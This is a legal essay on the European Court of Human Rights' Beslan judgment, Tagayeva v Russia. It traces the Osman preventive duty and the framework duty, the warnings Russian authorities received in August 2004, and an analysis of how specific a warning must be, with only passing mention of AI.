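# Tagayeva v Russia and the State's Duty to Act on Warnings of Mass Killing, from the Beslan Intelligence to Warnings about AI

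## The right to life and the duty to prevent killings by others

In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (April 2017), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated the right to life because its authorities did not act adequately on intelligence before the terrorist attack on a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, on 1 September 2004. The intelligence had warned that an attack on a school in the region would come that day. The judgment belongs to a line of cases on when a state must act on a warning of a killing. The Court has not decided whether warnings about artificial intelligence, from the companies that build it or from scientists, could put a state under the same duty, so any answer has to rest on analogy with cases about gunmen, violent husbands and terrorists.

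### The Convention and the Court

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that European governments concluded in 1950 within the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. It lists rights that each member state must secure to everyone within its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights, set up in Strasbourg in 1959, decides complaints that a state has violated these rights. A person must normally try the state's own courts first. The Court's judgments bind the losing state, and the Committee of Ministers, on which the member governments sit, supervises how the state carries them out.

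The Convention bound Russia at the time of the Beslan attack and at the time of the judgment, but it no longer does. The Council of Europe excluded Russia on 16 March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, leaving 46 member states, according to its *Millions of Russians no longer protected by the European Convention* (2022). Russia ceased to be a party to the treaty on 16 September 2022, but the Court can still hear complaints about anything Russia did or failed to do up to that date. On that day, 17,450 such complaints were pending and Russia had yet to carry out 2,129 judgments and decisions in full, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). The Court has continued to rule on such complaints. Its *Article 2* list of right-to-life cases includes a judgment of 3 February 2026 on the treatment of the opposition leader Alexei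 Navalny in prison.

Only states answer to the Court. Nobody can bring a complaint there against a gunman, a terrorist group or a company. A victim can complain only that the state failed to stop the private party, or failed to regulate it properly. The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence, applies this rule to AI businesses too: the complaint lies against the government that should have supervised them. (The ESC is the European Social Charter, a companion treaty on social rights.)

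Complaints of this kind normally reach the Court after people have died. Survivors or relatives bring them, and the judges examine, often many years later, what officials did with the information they had. The Beslan judgment came thirteen years after the attack. The judges know the outcome, which the officials did not, so the Court held in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021) that it must assess a case from what the authorities knew at the relevant time.

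There are narrow exceptions. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the case law by the Court's staff, lists a few complaints that the Court examined even though the applicants were unhurt, because it accepted that the threat to them was serious. One came from people whom Hungary had excluded from a witness protection programme, and another from a man whose attacker had threatened to kill him while trying to break down his door with an axe. The Court did not accept that a newspaper article had put the Turkish politician Selahattin Demirtaş in comparable danger.

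### From a ban on killing to a duty to protect

Article 2 of the Convention begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The rest of the article mostly restrains the state's own soldiers, police and executioners. It forbids intentional killing, with an exception for the death penalty that later protocols removed for the states that accepted them. It allows potentially lethal force only where absolutely necessary, for instance to defend someone from violence.

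The duty to protect people from private killers grew out of that opening sentence. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a case about British soldiers who shot three members of the IRA in Gibraltar, the Court held that it must interpret Article 2 so that its safeguards are practical and effective. That principle reaches beyond shootings by soldiers, because a right to life that stopped the police from killing but let them ignore a man who had announced that he would kill would do little to protect his victim. The Court stated the wider duty in general terms in June 1998, in *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom*, a case brought by a woman with leukaemia. It said that a state must refrain from unlawful killing and must also take appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of those within its jurisdiction. Four months later, the Court decided a London case about how far this duty went when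 the danger came from another private person.

### Osman v. the United Kingdom

In 1986 Paul Paget-Lewis, a teacher at a London school, became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He photographed the boy, gave him money and followed Ahmet's friend Leslie Green home. In the spring of 1987 obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, someone stole their files from the school office, and Paget-Lewis changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. The headmaster spoke to the police several times. A psychiatrist examined the teacher and did not find him mentally ill, and by the autumn he was working at other schools.

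Meanwhile, between May and November 1987, the Osmans reported that someone had thrown a brick through their window, burst their tyres, smashed a windscreen and put glue in their front-door lock. In December Paget-Lewis drove into a van in which Leslie Green was a passenger. The van's driver told the police that Paget-Lewis had spoken of "doing life" in a few months. A week later Paget-Lewis told education officials that he blamed a deputy headmaster, Mr Perkins, for the loss of his job, and alluded to Hungerford, the town where a gunman had killed sixteen people that year. On 17 December officers went to his house to arrest him for criminal damage, but he was away teaching at a school they did not know about. They entered his name in the national police computer in January and took no other active step to find him. On 7 March 1988, armed with a shotgun, he killed Ahmet's father, Ali Osman,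 and wounded Ahmet, then drove to Perkins's home, where he wounded Perkins and killed his son. When the police arrested him, he told them he had given them "all the warning signs".

The English courts dismissed the family's negligence claim, holding that public policy protected the police from such actions, and Ahmet and his mother complained to Strasbourg. The British government did not deny that Article 2 could require the police to protect one person from another, but it argued for a narrow duty. The authorities would breach it only if they had assumed responsibility for the victim's safety and their failure amounted to gross dereliction or wilful disregard of their duty to protect life.

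The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) rejected that standard as too rigid for so fundamental a right. The judges were also unwilling to make the police answerable for every murder that somebody had feared. Human conduct is unpredictable, police forces have to set priorities, and suspects have rights too, so the duty must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. The test that came out of this compromise still governs the field, and it comes down to four questions:

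1. Did the authorities know of the danger at the time, or ought they to have known?
2. Was there a real and immediate risk to life?
3. To whom? (In *Osman* the answer had to be an identified individual or individuals.)
4. Did the authorities fail to take steps within their powers which, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid that risk?

Briggs (2021) points out in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?* that knowledge, risk and an identified victim together determine whether the authorities owed a duty. The Court assesses whether the steps they took were adequate only if they owed one. The duty is to take appropriate measures, so officials who do so in response to a known threat do not violate Article 2 merely because the killer succeeds.

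On the facts, the Court found no violation of Article 2, because it could find no decisive stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that the Osman family's lives were at real and immediate risk. It accepted that the headmaster had probably told the police about the graffiti, the files and the change of name, although the officers could not remember hearing of all of it. But nothing he told them suggested that a life was in danger. The vandalism was not life-threatening, and no evidence tied it to Paget-Lewis. The remark about Hungerford, if he made it, more likely concerned Perkins, and the collision was in all probability aimed at Leslie Green. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, had reached the same conclusion by only ten votes to seven.

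The result is open to criticism. The detective on the case had written in December 1987 that nobody doubted Paget-Lewis was behind the vandalism, although evidence was lacking, and Paget-Lewis had by then talked about a life sentence and a massacre. Briggs argues more generally that the Court praises Article 2 as a basic value of democratic societies but reads the conditions of the duty so narrowly that few people can rely on it. However, the point about suspects' rights is strong here, because the police could not lawfully lock up or search everyone whom a school found disturbing, and they reasonably believed that they lacked the grounds to detain or search Paget-Lewis.

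The judges also doubted that searching his home, or trying to detain him under mental health law, would have stopped him. That standard is harder to meet than the wording of the test suggests, which refers only to steps that "might have been expected" to avoid the risk. Later case law has tended towards the easier standard. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a case about sexual abuse of children, the Court considered it enough that the authorities had failed to take available measures with a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm.

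*Osman* also does not define "real" or "immediate". Its requirement of an identified victim suits cases of stalking much better than cases where the attacker will shoot whoever is there. The Court has since applied the test to dangers facing members of the public who could not have been identified beforehand, including the hostages at Beslan. Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, describes these extensions as a series of modifications that have made the test's logic hard to find.

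### The preventive duty and the framework duty

The preventive duty in *Osman*, also called the operational duty, requires the authorities to take practical steps against a particular known threat to life. If a woman tells the police that her estranged husband keeps threatening to kill her, for example, they must assess how dangerous he is. If the risk to her life is real and immediate, they must use the powers they have, such as enforcing a protection order or arresting him. In *Y and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a woman's husband harassed her for nine months and then killed her. The authorities had responded immediately to only one of her complaints and had not properly assessed the risk. The Court found that a proper assessment would have revealed the danger.

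Article 2 also contains a framework duty, a standing duty to have laws, regulators and procedures that protect life in general. For example, a state needs rules about who may own a gun, and officials who apply them, whether or not any particular gun owner has threatened anybody. The duty covers private as well as public activity, and the Court has applied it to hospitals, building sites, roads and dangerous industries. States have considerable freedom in choosing how to meet it.

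The preventive duty and the framework duty require the state to know different things. Stoyanova (2020) explains in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the preventive duty applies only if the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to particular people. The framework duty applies all the time, and the state need only be aware, or be expected to be aware, of a general problem. The person who complains "just happens to be a representative victim" of that problem. A warning too vague to oblige the police to guard anyone can therefore still count against a government that has no rules on the subject.

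A single death can raise both duties, and the Court does not always distinguish between them. Briggs gives the example of *Kemaloğlu v. Turkey* (2012), in which a school closed early because of a blizzard, the municipal bus did not come, and a boy froze to death walking home. The school had no proper arrangements for getting pupils home in such weather, and nobody stopped the boy from setting out alone. The Court criticised both failures without making clear which made Turkey responsible.

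### Outside the Convention

States that the Convention does not bind may still have a comparable duty under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty whose parties include the United States and Russia. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, adopted *General comment No. 36* in 2018. It interprets the right to life as requiring laws or other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and entities, so long as the burden on the state is not disproportionate. As worded, this is a lower threshold than a real and immediate risk. The comment is an authoritative interpretation of the treaty but does not itself bind states.

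## What the Russian authorities knew before Beslan and what the Court decided

Beslan is a town of about 35,000 people in North Ossetia, a republic in Russia's North Caucasus. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), more than 1,200 people gathered in the courtyard of School No. 1 on the morning of 1 September 2004 for the Day of Knowledge, the ceremony that opens the Russian school year. Many parents had brought younger children, partly because several kindergartens were closed. At about 9.05 a.m. at least thirty-two armed people surrounded the crowd, fired into the air and forced 1,128 people, including some 800 children, into the building. They packed the hostages into a gymnasium of about 250 square metres and hung bombs above them. They killed sixteen men on the first day, and from the second day they refused the hostages water.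 They demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya, a nearby republic where it was fighting separatists, and recognise Chechnya's independence. Shortly after 1 p.m. on 3 September explosions went off in the gymnasium, the attackers fired on hostages who ran out, and the security forces stormed the school. More than 330 people died.

### The warnings of August 2004

The attack followed several others that summer. In June a large group of fighters raided Nazran, the biggest town in Ingushetia, the republic between North Ossetia and Chechnya, and over ninety people died. On 24 August two airliners from the same Moscow airport exploded in mid-air, killing ninety, and on 31 August a suicide bomber killed ten people outside a Moscow metro station. Shamil Basayev, the underground leader of the Chechen separatists, either claimed these attacks or was blamed for them. Any police chief in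 the region could have guessed that more would follow, but the North Ossetian Ministry of the Interior, which ran the republic's police, also had intelligence.

On 18 August the ministry sent telex no. 1751 to all its local departments, reporting that fighters were moving from the plains of Ingushetia and Chechnya into the mountainous, wooded country along the border between Ingushetia and North Ossetia. The fighters presumably planned to meet in mid-August, and afterwards they intended to carry out an attack in North Ossetia "similar to that in Budennovsk". They would take hostages at a civilian site and demand the withdrawal of Russian troops from Chechnya. A large sum in foreign currency had apparently come from Turkey. The ministry said it was sending this information so that the departments would take preventive measures.

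In June 1995, Basayev's men captured over 1,500 people in a hospital in Budennovsk, a town in the Stavropol Region of southern Russia. The telex's comparison with that attack gave a local police chief a fair idea of how many hostages the fighters might want and what sort of people they might choose, but the telex did not specify the building or the day.

The ministry sent further telexes on 25, 27 and 28 August about security on the Day of Knowledge, the heightened terrorist threat in the region and the prevention of possible attacks, and it put its staff on high alert. On 27 August it also issued Decree no. 500, on public order at schools and other educational establishments on the Day of Knowledge, and sent it to every district police station. The decree called for more mobile posts and more officers near the school gatherings, and for measures against terrorism and hostage-taking in the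 settlements along the border with Ingushetia. The head of each district police department had to inform the schools, draw up a plan for every gathering, brief the officers in person, check on the gatherings every hour and keep staff in reserve.

The Court read the documents together and found that several issued after 25 August linked the expected attack itself with the opening of the school year on 1 September. Taken alone, Decree no. 500 could pass for ordinary policing of a public holiday in a violent year, and the telex of 18 August had not mentioned schools. Directives from the Ministry of the Interior and the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, also specified the area at risk. It centred on a forested part of the Malgobek District in Ingushetia, where officials had recorded an armed group gathering, and included the neighbouring parts of North Ossetia.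 Among these was the Pravoberezhny District, whose police station stood next door to School No. 1.

Russia could hardly deny that it had expected an attack, and its defence in Strasbourg was that federal bodies had taken adequate precautions against it. The applicants did not claim that anyone had named School No. 1 as the target. According to the Court, the intelligence indicated only an attack on an educational facility somewhere near the Malgobek District on 1 September.

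### The morning of the attack

In late August at least thirty fighters were camping and training between the villages of Psedakh and Sagopshi in the Malgobek District. In the early hours of 1 September they crossed into North Ossetia in a GAZ-66 heavy utility truck. At 7.30 a.m. a major from the North Ossetian ministry stopped the truck for inspection on the border at Khurikau. The fighters disarmed him, put him in the back seat of his own car and drove on to Beslan with both vehicles. The major later escaped and gave evidence.

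Police in the two republics had orders to check suspicious vehicles and close the secondary roads between the republics. Yet more than thirty armed men travelled at least 35 kilometres from the border to the centre of the area's largest town, at a fairly busy time of the morning, and the major was the only officer they met. Officials later acknowledged that the local police lacked the resources for constant inspections on the scale the threat required.

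One police officer, named in the judgment as Fatima D., was at the ceremony. She had no weapon, mobile phone or radio, and when the attackers arrived she tried to alert her colleagues from a landline in the school. The traffic officer who normally stood outside was not there. The applicants pointed to evidence from local policemen that their superiors had sent them to line the route of the North Ossetian president's convoy through the town. The Court did not settle whether that was the reason, but it found that security at the school appeared to have been lighter than usual, five days after a decree had called for it to be increased.

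The judges had no information that anybody had warned the town's civilian authorities or the school's administrators, although Decree no. 500 required the police to warn them. The judges considered it obvious that nobody had warned the families, who brought toddlers to the school expecting a party. The ministry in Vladikavkaz, the regional capital, learned of the seizure at 9.25 a.m.

### The case against Russia and the government's answer

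Between 2007 and 2011, 447 Russian citizens lodged seven complaints with the Court, and 409 applicants remained by the time of the judgment. Some had been hostages and others had lost relatives. On prevention, they argued that the authorities knew of a real and immediate threat to pupils, their families and their teachers, an identifiable class of people, in schools that the police could reasonably have picked out. They said that School No. 1, the largest in Beslan, should have been near the top of any list. As far as the applicants could see, the authorities had only passed detailed information down to regional and local bodies. They had mounted no counter-terrorist operation in advance and had no apparent plan for responding if an attack succeeded, and there was no sign that anyone had checked whether the local police were carrying out their instructions.

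The government relied on a report that Russian experts completed in December 2005. A Russian court declared the report void in November 2006, but the authorities kept using it because it covered so many of the facts. The experts concluded that the Ministry of the Interior and the other federal bodies took every necessary precaution. They blamed the local police in Ingushetia and Beslan for failings that allowed the armed group to assemble, train, cross the border and take the school without much opposition. Prosecutors charged local officers with professional negligence based on these conclusions.

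This defence has some merit as an account of policing, since a ministry cannot guard every school itself and has to rely on district stations to carry out its orders. In Strasbourg, though, it was close to an admission, as the applicants said, because a state answers for its junior officials as well as its senior ones. The Court did not explicitly rule on the point, but throughout its reasoning on prevention it treated "the authorities" as a single body. In a later part of the judgment, on the rescue operation, it described its task as deciding whether "the State as a whole" had complied with the Convention.

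In Strasbourg, the Russian government relied on the guilt of local officers whom no Russian court had convicted. Pinto de Albuquerque (2017) recalled in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pinto de Albuquerque* that an amnesty had stopped the case against the Beslan officers and that the officers from the Malgobek District had been acquitted.

### The counter-terrorism experts

The applicants also submitted a report by two British specialists: Ralph Roche, a solicitor who advises on policing and human rights, and George McCauley, a former head of the Special Operations Branch of the Police Service of Northern Ireland. They wrote it from open sources in 2014 at the request of the European Human Rights Advocacy Centre, which represented one group of applicants.

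Roche and McCauley assessed separately whether the threat was "real" and whether it was "immediate". They considered it real because the ministry's own orders and telexes had verified it, and immediate because the information pointed to an attack on a particular day. The location was not exact, but it was specific enough to act on. No town on the Ossetian side within 20 kilometres of the Malgobek border was bigger than Beslan, so they concluded that schools there and in the neighbouring towns were under a real and immediate threat that day. They also suspected from the detail in the telexes that the authorities had an informer in the group or were intercepting its communications.

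They then sorted the possible responses into three kinds.

- **Denying the target.** The authorities could have postponed the opening of the school year in a defined area. That would have been unprecedented, but it would have deprived the attackers of the crowd they wanted.
- **Intervening.** They could have moved against the group before it set out. The experts acknowledged that anything they wrote here was speculation. The authorities might have held back to protect a source, or because a raid would have put the security forces in serious danger. But the danger was likely to be greater if the group succeeded, and in the experts' view the need to protect a source could not justify putting lives at serious risk.
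- **Guarding.** They could have sent large, visible forces to search for the group, set up vehicle checkpoints on the main roads and around the likely towns, and posted officers at the schools. The experts called what the authorities actually did "essentially passive" and "seriously inadequate".

For comparison, they described how they would expect the United Kingdom to respond to a similar threat. Senior police officers would run a command centre with a clear chain of responsibility, working with the army and the security services. A government committee would make sure they had the necessary resources, and armed officers would stand in plain view at the potential targets.

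One side's lawyers commissioned this report, and its authors did not see Russia's secret files. But they made concessions that hired advocates might have left out. They accepted that no security measure could have guaranteed that the attack would fail, and they found nothing to criticise in how the authorities later negotiated with the hostage-takers. They claimed only that properly equipped armed police at the school might have held off the attackers long enough for a significant number of people to escape. About a hundred people, mostly adults and older pupils, did escape in the first minutes.

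### The Court's reasoning on prevention

The European Court of Human Rights first acknowledged the difficulties terrorism poses for modern states and the danger of judging with hindsight. It said it would examine operational decisions that directly affect people's lives, but not a government's political choices in fighting terrorism. It then restated the *Osman* test and added, in one sentence, that the preventive duty can also require general protection for society when nobody can identify the victims beforehand. It cited three earlier judgments, on Italy and Greece, for this point.

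The judges next asked whether the authorities had enough information to conclude that lives were at real and immediate risk. They distinguished the case from *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, about the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, where they had found no evidence that the authorities had any specific information in advance. Before Beslan, the authorities' own documents gave the area, method, date and type of target, and the high alert showed that officials thought the attack was close.

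The judges considered the documents alongside the attacks of the previous ten years. Besides the hospital in Budennovsk, Chechen separatists had seized a maternity ward in Kizlyar, in the republic of Dagestan, in January 1996, and a Moscow theatre with over 800 people inside in October 2002. Each time they used the hostages to draw attention to Chechnya, and many people died. The separatists had shown that they would attack the most vulnerable civilians, and the ministry itself had compared the threat to an earlier attack in its first telex. The Court held that, against this background, the information confirmed a real and immediate risk to life.

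Although the authorities could not say which school was the target, the Court considered it reasonable, given a threat "of such magnitude, predictability and imminence", to expect some protection at every educational facility in the districts concerned, along with other steps to detect, deter and neutralise the attackers as early as possible. This step is decisive, but the judgment is slightly inconsistent about who was at risk. When the judges posed the question, they asked about a risk to "identified individuals", whom they described as the pupils, staff and visitors of School No. 1, though nobody could have identified those people in August 2004. In their answer, they referred to the "potential target population", including the children and adults who would attend Day of Knowledge celebrations in the area. The second description fits the evidence. The authorities owed protection to everyone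 at those celebrations, including the people in the courtyard of School No. 1.

The Court found nothing in the material before it to indicate that the authorities had tried to deal with the group in Ingushetia, although they knew it had gathered there. The police in North Ossetia had set up some vehicle checks, with the gaps already described. Decree no. 500 had gone to every district station, but the judges inferred from what happened at the school that the local police did not fully understand how serious the threat was.

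The Court's most general criticism was that the authorities had not organised their response properly. Because the advance information was relatively specific, the judges considered that the authorities had sufficient control over the situation, at least in the last days before 1 September, to do so. They could reasonably have set up a single coordinating body to handle the threat, allocate resources and keep in constant touch with officers on the ground. The Court found no discernible effort to create one. It could not even tell whether regional officials had taken into account that the local police lacked the resources for road checks. This also answered the government's defence, because a ministry that monitored its orders would have found out that the district could not carry them out.

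The judges left the choice of tactics to the security services, because police officers have information that the public does not, often have to decide quickly, and in counter-terrorist work face secretive groups whose members are willing to die. Whether to guard the likely targets or go after the attackers was "a question of tactical choice". But the authorities had to choose measures that could reasonably be judged capable of preventing or minimising the known risk. The Court held that Russia had taken no such measures and had breached its positive obligations under Article 2 towards all the applicants.

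In this part of the judgment, the Court did not find that better precautions would have saved School No. 1. Some two dozen extra police might well have lost a gunfight against attackers with machine guns and explosives. The Court required only measures that could reasonably be expected to avoid the risk "or at least mitigate" it. This test was easier for the applicants to meet than the one in the Osman family's case, where the judges doubted whether a search or a detention would have stopped the killer. A critic could object that Russia lost without proof that its omissions caused a single death, but the authorities had neglected nearly every precaution that might have shown whether lives could be saved, including a telephone call to the headteacher.

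The hindsight objection is weaker than usual in such cases because the documents predate the attack, and the officials who wrote them had already concluded that schools near the border needed special protection that day. The Court was largely holding the Russian authorities to their own assessment. Its finding on what they knew is therefore firmer than any it could have made about the effect of a different police deployment.

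### The votes and the separate opinions

A chamber of seven judges found unanimously that Russia had failed in its duty to take preventive measures and had not investigated effectively. By five votes to two, it also found that the authorities had failed to plan and control the rescue so as to minimise the risk to life and had used more lethal force than was absolutely necessary.

The two judges in the minority on the rescue, Khanlar Hajiyev and Dmitry Dedov, the judge elected in respect of Russia, objected in their joint opinion to much of what the majority had written about the storming of the school. They thought the officers had faced an almost impossible task and the evidence was too contradictory to show that state weapons had killed hostages. Even so, they agreed that Russia had violated its duty to prevent the threat, which they called the most important issue in the case. The authorities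 knew that the threat was real and that the group was training in a forested area, but had taken no reasonable measures to find the fighters, isolate them or stop them from reaching a populated place.

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque agreed with the finding on prevention and considered it new. He described the people at risk as "a group of unidentified people in Beslan and its surroundings", making explicit what the other judges had covered in a sentence about the general protection of society. He praised the judgment for recognising a positive obligation to prevent terrorist acts "in certain circumstances". He dissented on the right to an effective remedy in Article 13 of the Convention. The Court found no violation of that right by six votes to one, partly because the victims had received compensation and partly because criminal trials and two parliamentary inquiries had made many facts public.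 He did not accept that trials ending in an amnesty and acquittals counted in the state's favour.

According to *Victims placed at the centre in Beslan School Siege Judgment* (Gavron and Clifford, 2017), lawyers soon came to regard the judgment as a high point in the protection of hostages. Gavron and Clifford worked for the centre that had represented one group of applicants, and Gavron had advised on the case.

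### Compensation and Russia's reaction

The Court awarded 10,000 euros for each close relative killed. Survivors received 7,000 euros for grave injuries, 5,000 for injuries of medium gravity, and 3,000 if they had light injuries or had been hostages or escaped. Emma Tagayeva, the first listed applicant, received 20,000 euros for the deaths of her sons Alan and Aslan. The awards covered all the violations together, with no separate amount for the failure to act on the warnings. The Court awarded nothing for medical costs or lost earnings, because nobody had established how individual victims had died or been injured.

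Russia had argued that the applicants should get nothing more. The families had already received payments from the federal and regional governments, and a relief fund financed by donations had paid a million roubles, about 27,000 euros at the time, for each person who died. The fund's payment was well over the sum the Court set for a death, and the judges said they had taken such payments into account.

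To prevent a repetition, the Court also asked for an investigation that would clarify how state forces had used indiscriminate weapons and would give victims access to the key expert reports. It suggested better training, public acknowledgement of the violations, clear rules on lethal force and better arrangements for cooperation between military, security and civilian authorities. Only the last of these comes close to addressing the problem of a warning that reaches a police station and is not passed on. The judges gave no instructions on how Russian agencies should pass on intelligence or check that someone has acted on it.

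The Moscow Times (2017) reported that on the day of the judgment the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the Kremlin disagreed with the ruling, and the Justice Ministry promised to appeal. Russia's representative at the Court appealed and accused the judges of double standards, according to Caucasian Knot (2017), a news site that covers the Caucasus. Taimuraz Chedjemov of the Beslan Mothers, an organisation of former hostages and bereaved relatives, saw nothing new in this and said the authorities had blamed only the terrorists from the beginning.

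The challenge failed, and the judgment became final on 18 September 2017. A day later the Justice Ministry changed its tone and said Russia would abide by the ruling and pay, according to Reuters' *Russia to pay damages for Beslan school siege after European court ruling* (2017). The compensation totalled 2.955 million euros for the 409 applicants. Caucasian Knot's *Authorities report compensation to victims of terror act in Beslan* (2019) reported that by September 2019 the ministry had paid everyone except one woman, whose heirs had not yet submitted the necessary documents.

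Compensation was the easier part of the judgment to carry out, and victims' organisations maintained that Russia had not carried out the rest. Ella Kesayeva, who headed the victims' group Voice of Beslan, told Caucasian Knot that the victims had waited three months after the Court's decision and then petitioned for an investigation into the use of tanks, flame-throwers and grenade launchers. The criminal case was still open on the nineteenth anniversary of the attack, and the Beslan Mothers planned to ask a court to lift the ban on prosecuting members of the headquarters that ran the rescue, according to Caucasian Knot's *"Beslan Mothers" call on to speed up inquiry into terror act* (2023). A year later they met Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, and said afterwards that the case still had many blank spots, according to Caucasian Knot's *"Beslan Mothers" tell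 about meeting with ICRF head* (2024).

### After Russia left the Convention

In 2022 the Court delivered another judgment on Beslan, in a separate application about the attack and the authorities' response to it. The Court treated the facts as connected to those of *Tagayeva*. Russia's departure from the Convention that year did not cancel the judgments against it. In 2025 the Court delivered another 156 judgments on Russia and found at least one violation in 153 of them, according to its country profile (European Court of Human Rights, 2026).

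The Committee of Ministers supervises Russia's compliance with the Beslan judgment together with *Finogenov*, as a group of cases on hostage rescues. It examined the group in June 2023 (Council of Europe, *Supervision of the execution of judgments of the ECHR*, 2023). The committee's president and the Council of Europe's secretary general then reminded Russia that its obligation to carry out judgments was unconditional, the Council announced. By the end of 2024, the ministers' representatives had recorded in the Council's *Cases pending against the Russian Federation* (2024) that Russia had stopped communicating with them about judgments altogether and that nothing indicated it had taken any measure to carry them out since 2022. In the same document, they asked their secretariat to keep an updated overview of what Russia still had to do in its leading cases.

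The Council of Europe's *Table of cases and groups of cases concerning the Russian Federation* (2025) still listed the hostage-rescue group of cases under enhanced supervision, as a "complex problem". The committee's latest information on these cases dated from August 2016, eight months before the Court decided the Beslan case.

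## How specific a warning must be

In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights based its finding against Russia on "sufficiently specific information" that the authorities had at least several days before the attack. The judges did not say how much detail is sufficient. A warning is more specific the more fully it identifies the attacker or other source of harm, the method, the target, the place and the time. In the Beslan case, the expected scale of the attack and the precedents for it also mattered. The Russian authorities had a fairly vague warning on 18 August and a much more precise one ten days later.

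| Part of the warning | Telex of 18 August | By the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Armed fighters on the move, no names | A group gathering in the Malgobek forest, no names |
| Method | Taking hostages | Taking hostages |
| Target | A civilian site | A school or other educational establishment |
| Place | North Ossetia | The districts next to the Malgobek forest |
| Time | Some time after a meeting in mid-August | 1 September |
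| Scale | Like the Budennovsk hospital | Like the Budennovsk hospital |
| Precedent | Budennovsk | Budennovsk, to which the Court added Kizlyar and the Moscow theatre |

### Removing one detail at a time

We can test which of these details the Court needed by removing them one by one and asking whether it would still have reached the same finding. The judges did not do this, so the answers are inferences from their reasoning.

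The authorities did not have the fighters' names, so the Court's finding cannot have depended on them. They did know roughly where a group was gathering, so they could have gone after it. Without that knowledge they could still have guarded the schools and stopped lorries at the border, and the Court would presumably still have expected them to. The method of attack matters even less, because a school needs much the same protection whether the attackers intend to take hostages or plant a bomb.

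Leaving out the kind of target would have weakened the warning more. If the authorities had known only that fighters would attack some civilian site near the Malgobek District on 1 September, an alert officer might have thought of schools, since every Russian school holds a gathering that day. Hospitals, markets and bus stations would also have been possible targets, and the police could not have guarded all of them properly. They could still have watched the roads, so the Court might have found a narrower violation.

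If the warning had not indicated a place, it would have covered all of Russia's tens of thousands of schools. Posting armed police at every one of them on the same morning would come close to the "impossible or disproportionate burden" that the Court has refused to impose since *Osman*. The government could have sent every head teacher a message, and the Court probably would not have found a violation if the government had done no more than that.

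The date was probably the most important detail, because it made the risk immediate and showed the police when to act. Officials had put the local police on high alert, which no police force can sustain for a whole school year.

The precedents made the threat believable, although they didn't indicate where or when the fighters would strike. A report that a gang planned to seize a thousand people to end a war might have seemed absurd in 1990, but the Russian security services could not reasonably think so after the hostage-takings in Budennovsk, Kizlyar and Moscow.

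### The telex of 18 August on its own

The first telex was a version of the Beslan warning without the school or the date. It is uncertain whether it would have been enough by itself to trigger the duty to act, and the Court did not need to decide. The Court's wording slightly suggests that it would not. The Court found that the authorities had control over the situation in the days immediately before the Day of Knowledge, and that they knew of the threat "at least several days" before the attack. Both descriptions fit the orders of 25 to 28 August better than a telex sent two weeks ahead.

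However, "at least" leaves room for an earlier date. The ministry thought the telex specific enough to ask every local department to take preventive measures. The Court also criticised the authorities for not trying to deal with the group while it was in Ingushetia, and they could have looked for the fighters there without knowing which building they would choose.

The telex alone would probably have obliged the authorities to search for the fighters and watch the border roads, but not to guard every hospital, school and theatre in North Ossetia for an unknown number of weeks. On this view, a vague warning still creates a duty, but a smaller one. The Court has not put it that way, and a government could object that, under the *Osman* test, a court must find a real and immediate risk before it considers what the authorities should have done about it. A court that kept strictly to that order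 might find that the risk in mid-August was not yet immediate and end its inquiry there.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, almost all the details of a warning were missing. Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre on 23 October 2002, and 125 hostages died after the security forces filled the building with a narcotic gas. Survivors and relatives complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the gas and the rescue, and some also complained that Russia had not prevented the seizure. These applicants pointed out that more than forty heavily armed people had travelled from Chechnya to the capital, which they thought impossible without help from law-enforcement officials. They also pointed out that the authorities had taken no security measures in the theatre.

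In March 2010 the Court dismissed the complaint about prevention in *Finogenov v Russia* as manifestly ill-founded, without a full examination. It held that not every presumed threat to life obliges the authorities to take concrete measures, and it found no evidence that they had any specific information about the planned attack. It contrasted the case with *McCann*, in which the British authorities knew in advance that an IRA team was planning an attack in Gibraltar. The Court later found against Russia over the planning of the rescue.

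The comparison with Beslan is useful because the cases were alike in many other ways. By 2002 Russia had already been through the hostage-takings at Budennovsk and Kizlyar, and the government told the Court that the man who planned the theatre attack had been responsible for many others, including a car bombing a few days earlier. The authorities therefore knew which movement was dangerous and that it took hundreds of hostages at a time. As far as the Court could tell, they did not know of any target, place or date. Knowing who is likely to attack and how is not enough to trigger the preventive duty.

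The Court could judge only the material it had, and much of that came from the government. Gavron and Clifford note that Russia disclosed an unusual amount in the Beslan case, for a case about the North Caucasus, because it wanted to prove that it had taken precautions. The documents instead showed how much it had known. If the government had withheld them, the Beslan complaint about prevention might have looked much more like the one about the theatre.

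### Schools and days

The place and the date matter so much because they determine how many places the police have to protect and for how long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that terrorists have threatened to attack one of 1,000 schools on one of 300 days. The police then have to cover 300,000 school-days (a school-day is one school on one day). If the threat is instead to one of 60 schools on a single known day, they have to cover only 60.

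A force with enough officers to guard 60 school-days can cover every school-day in the precise warning, but only one in 5,000 of those in the vague warning. If the attackers are equally likely to pick any school on any day covered by the warning, they are certain to meet a guard under the precise warning and have a 1 in 5,000 chance of meeting one under the vague warning.

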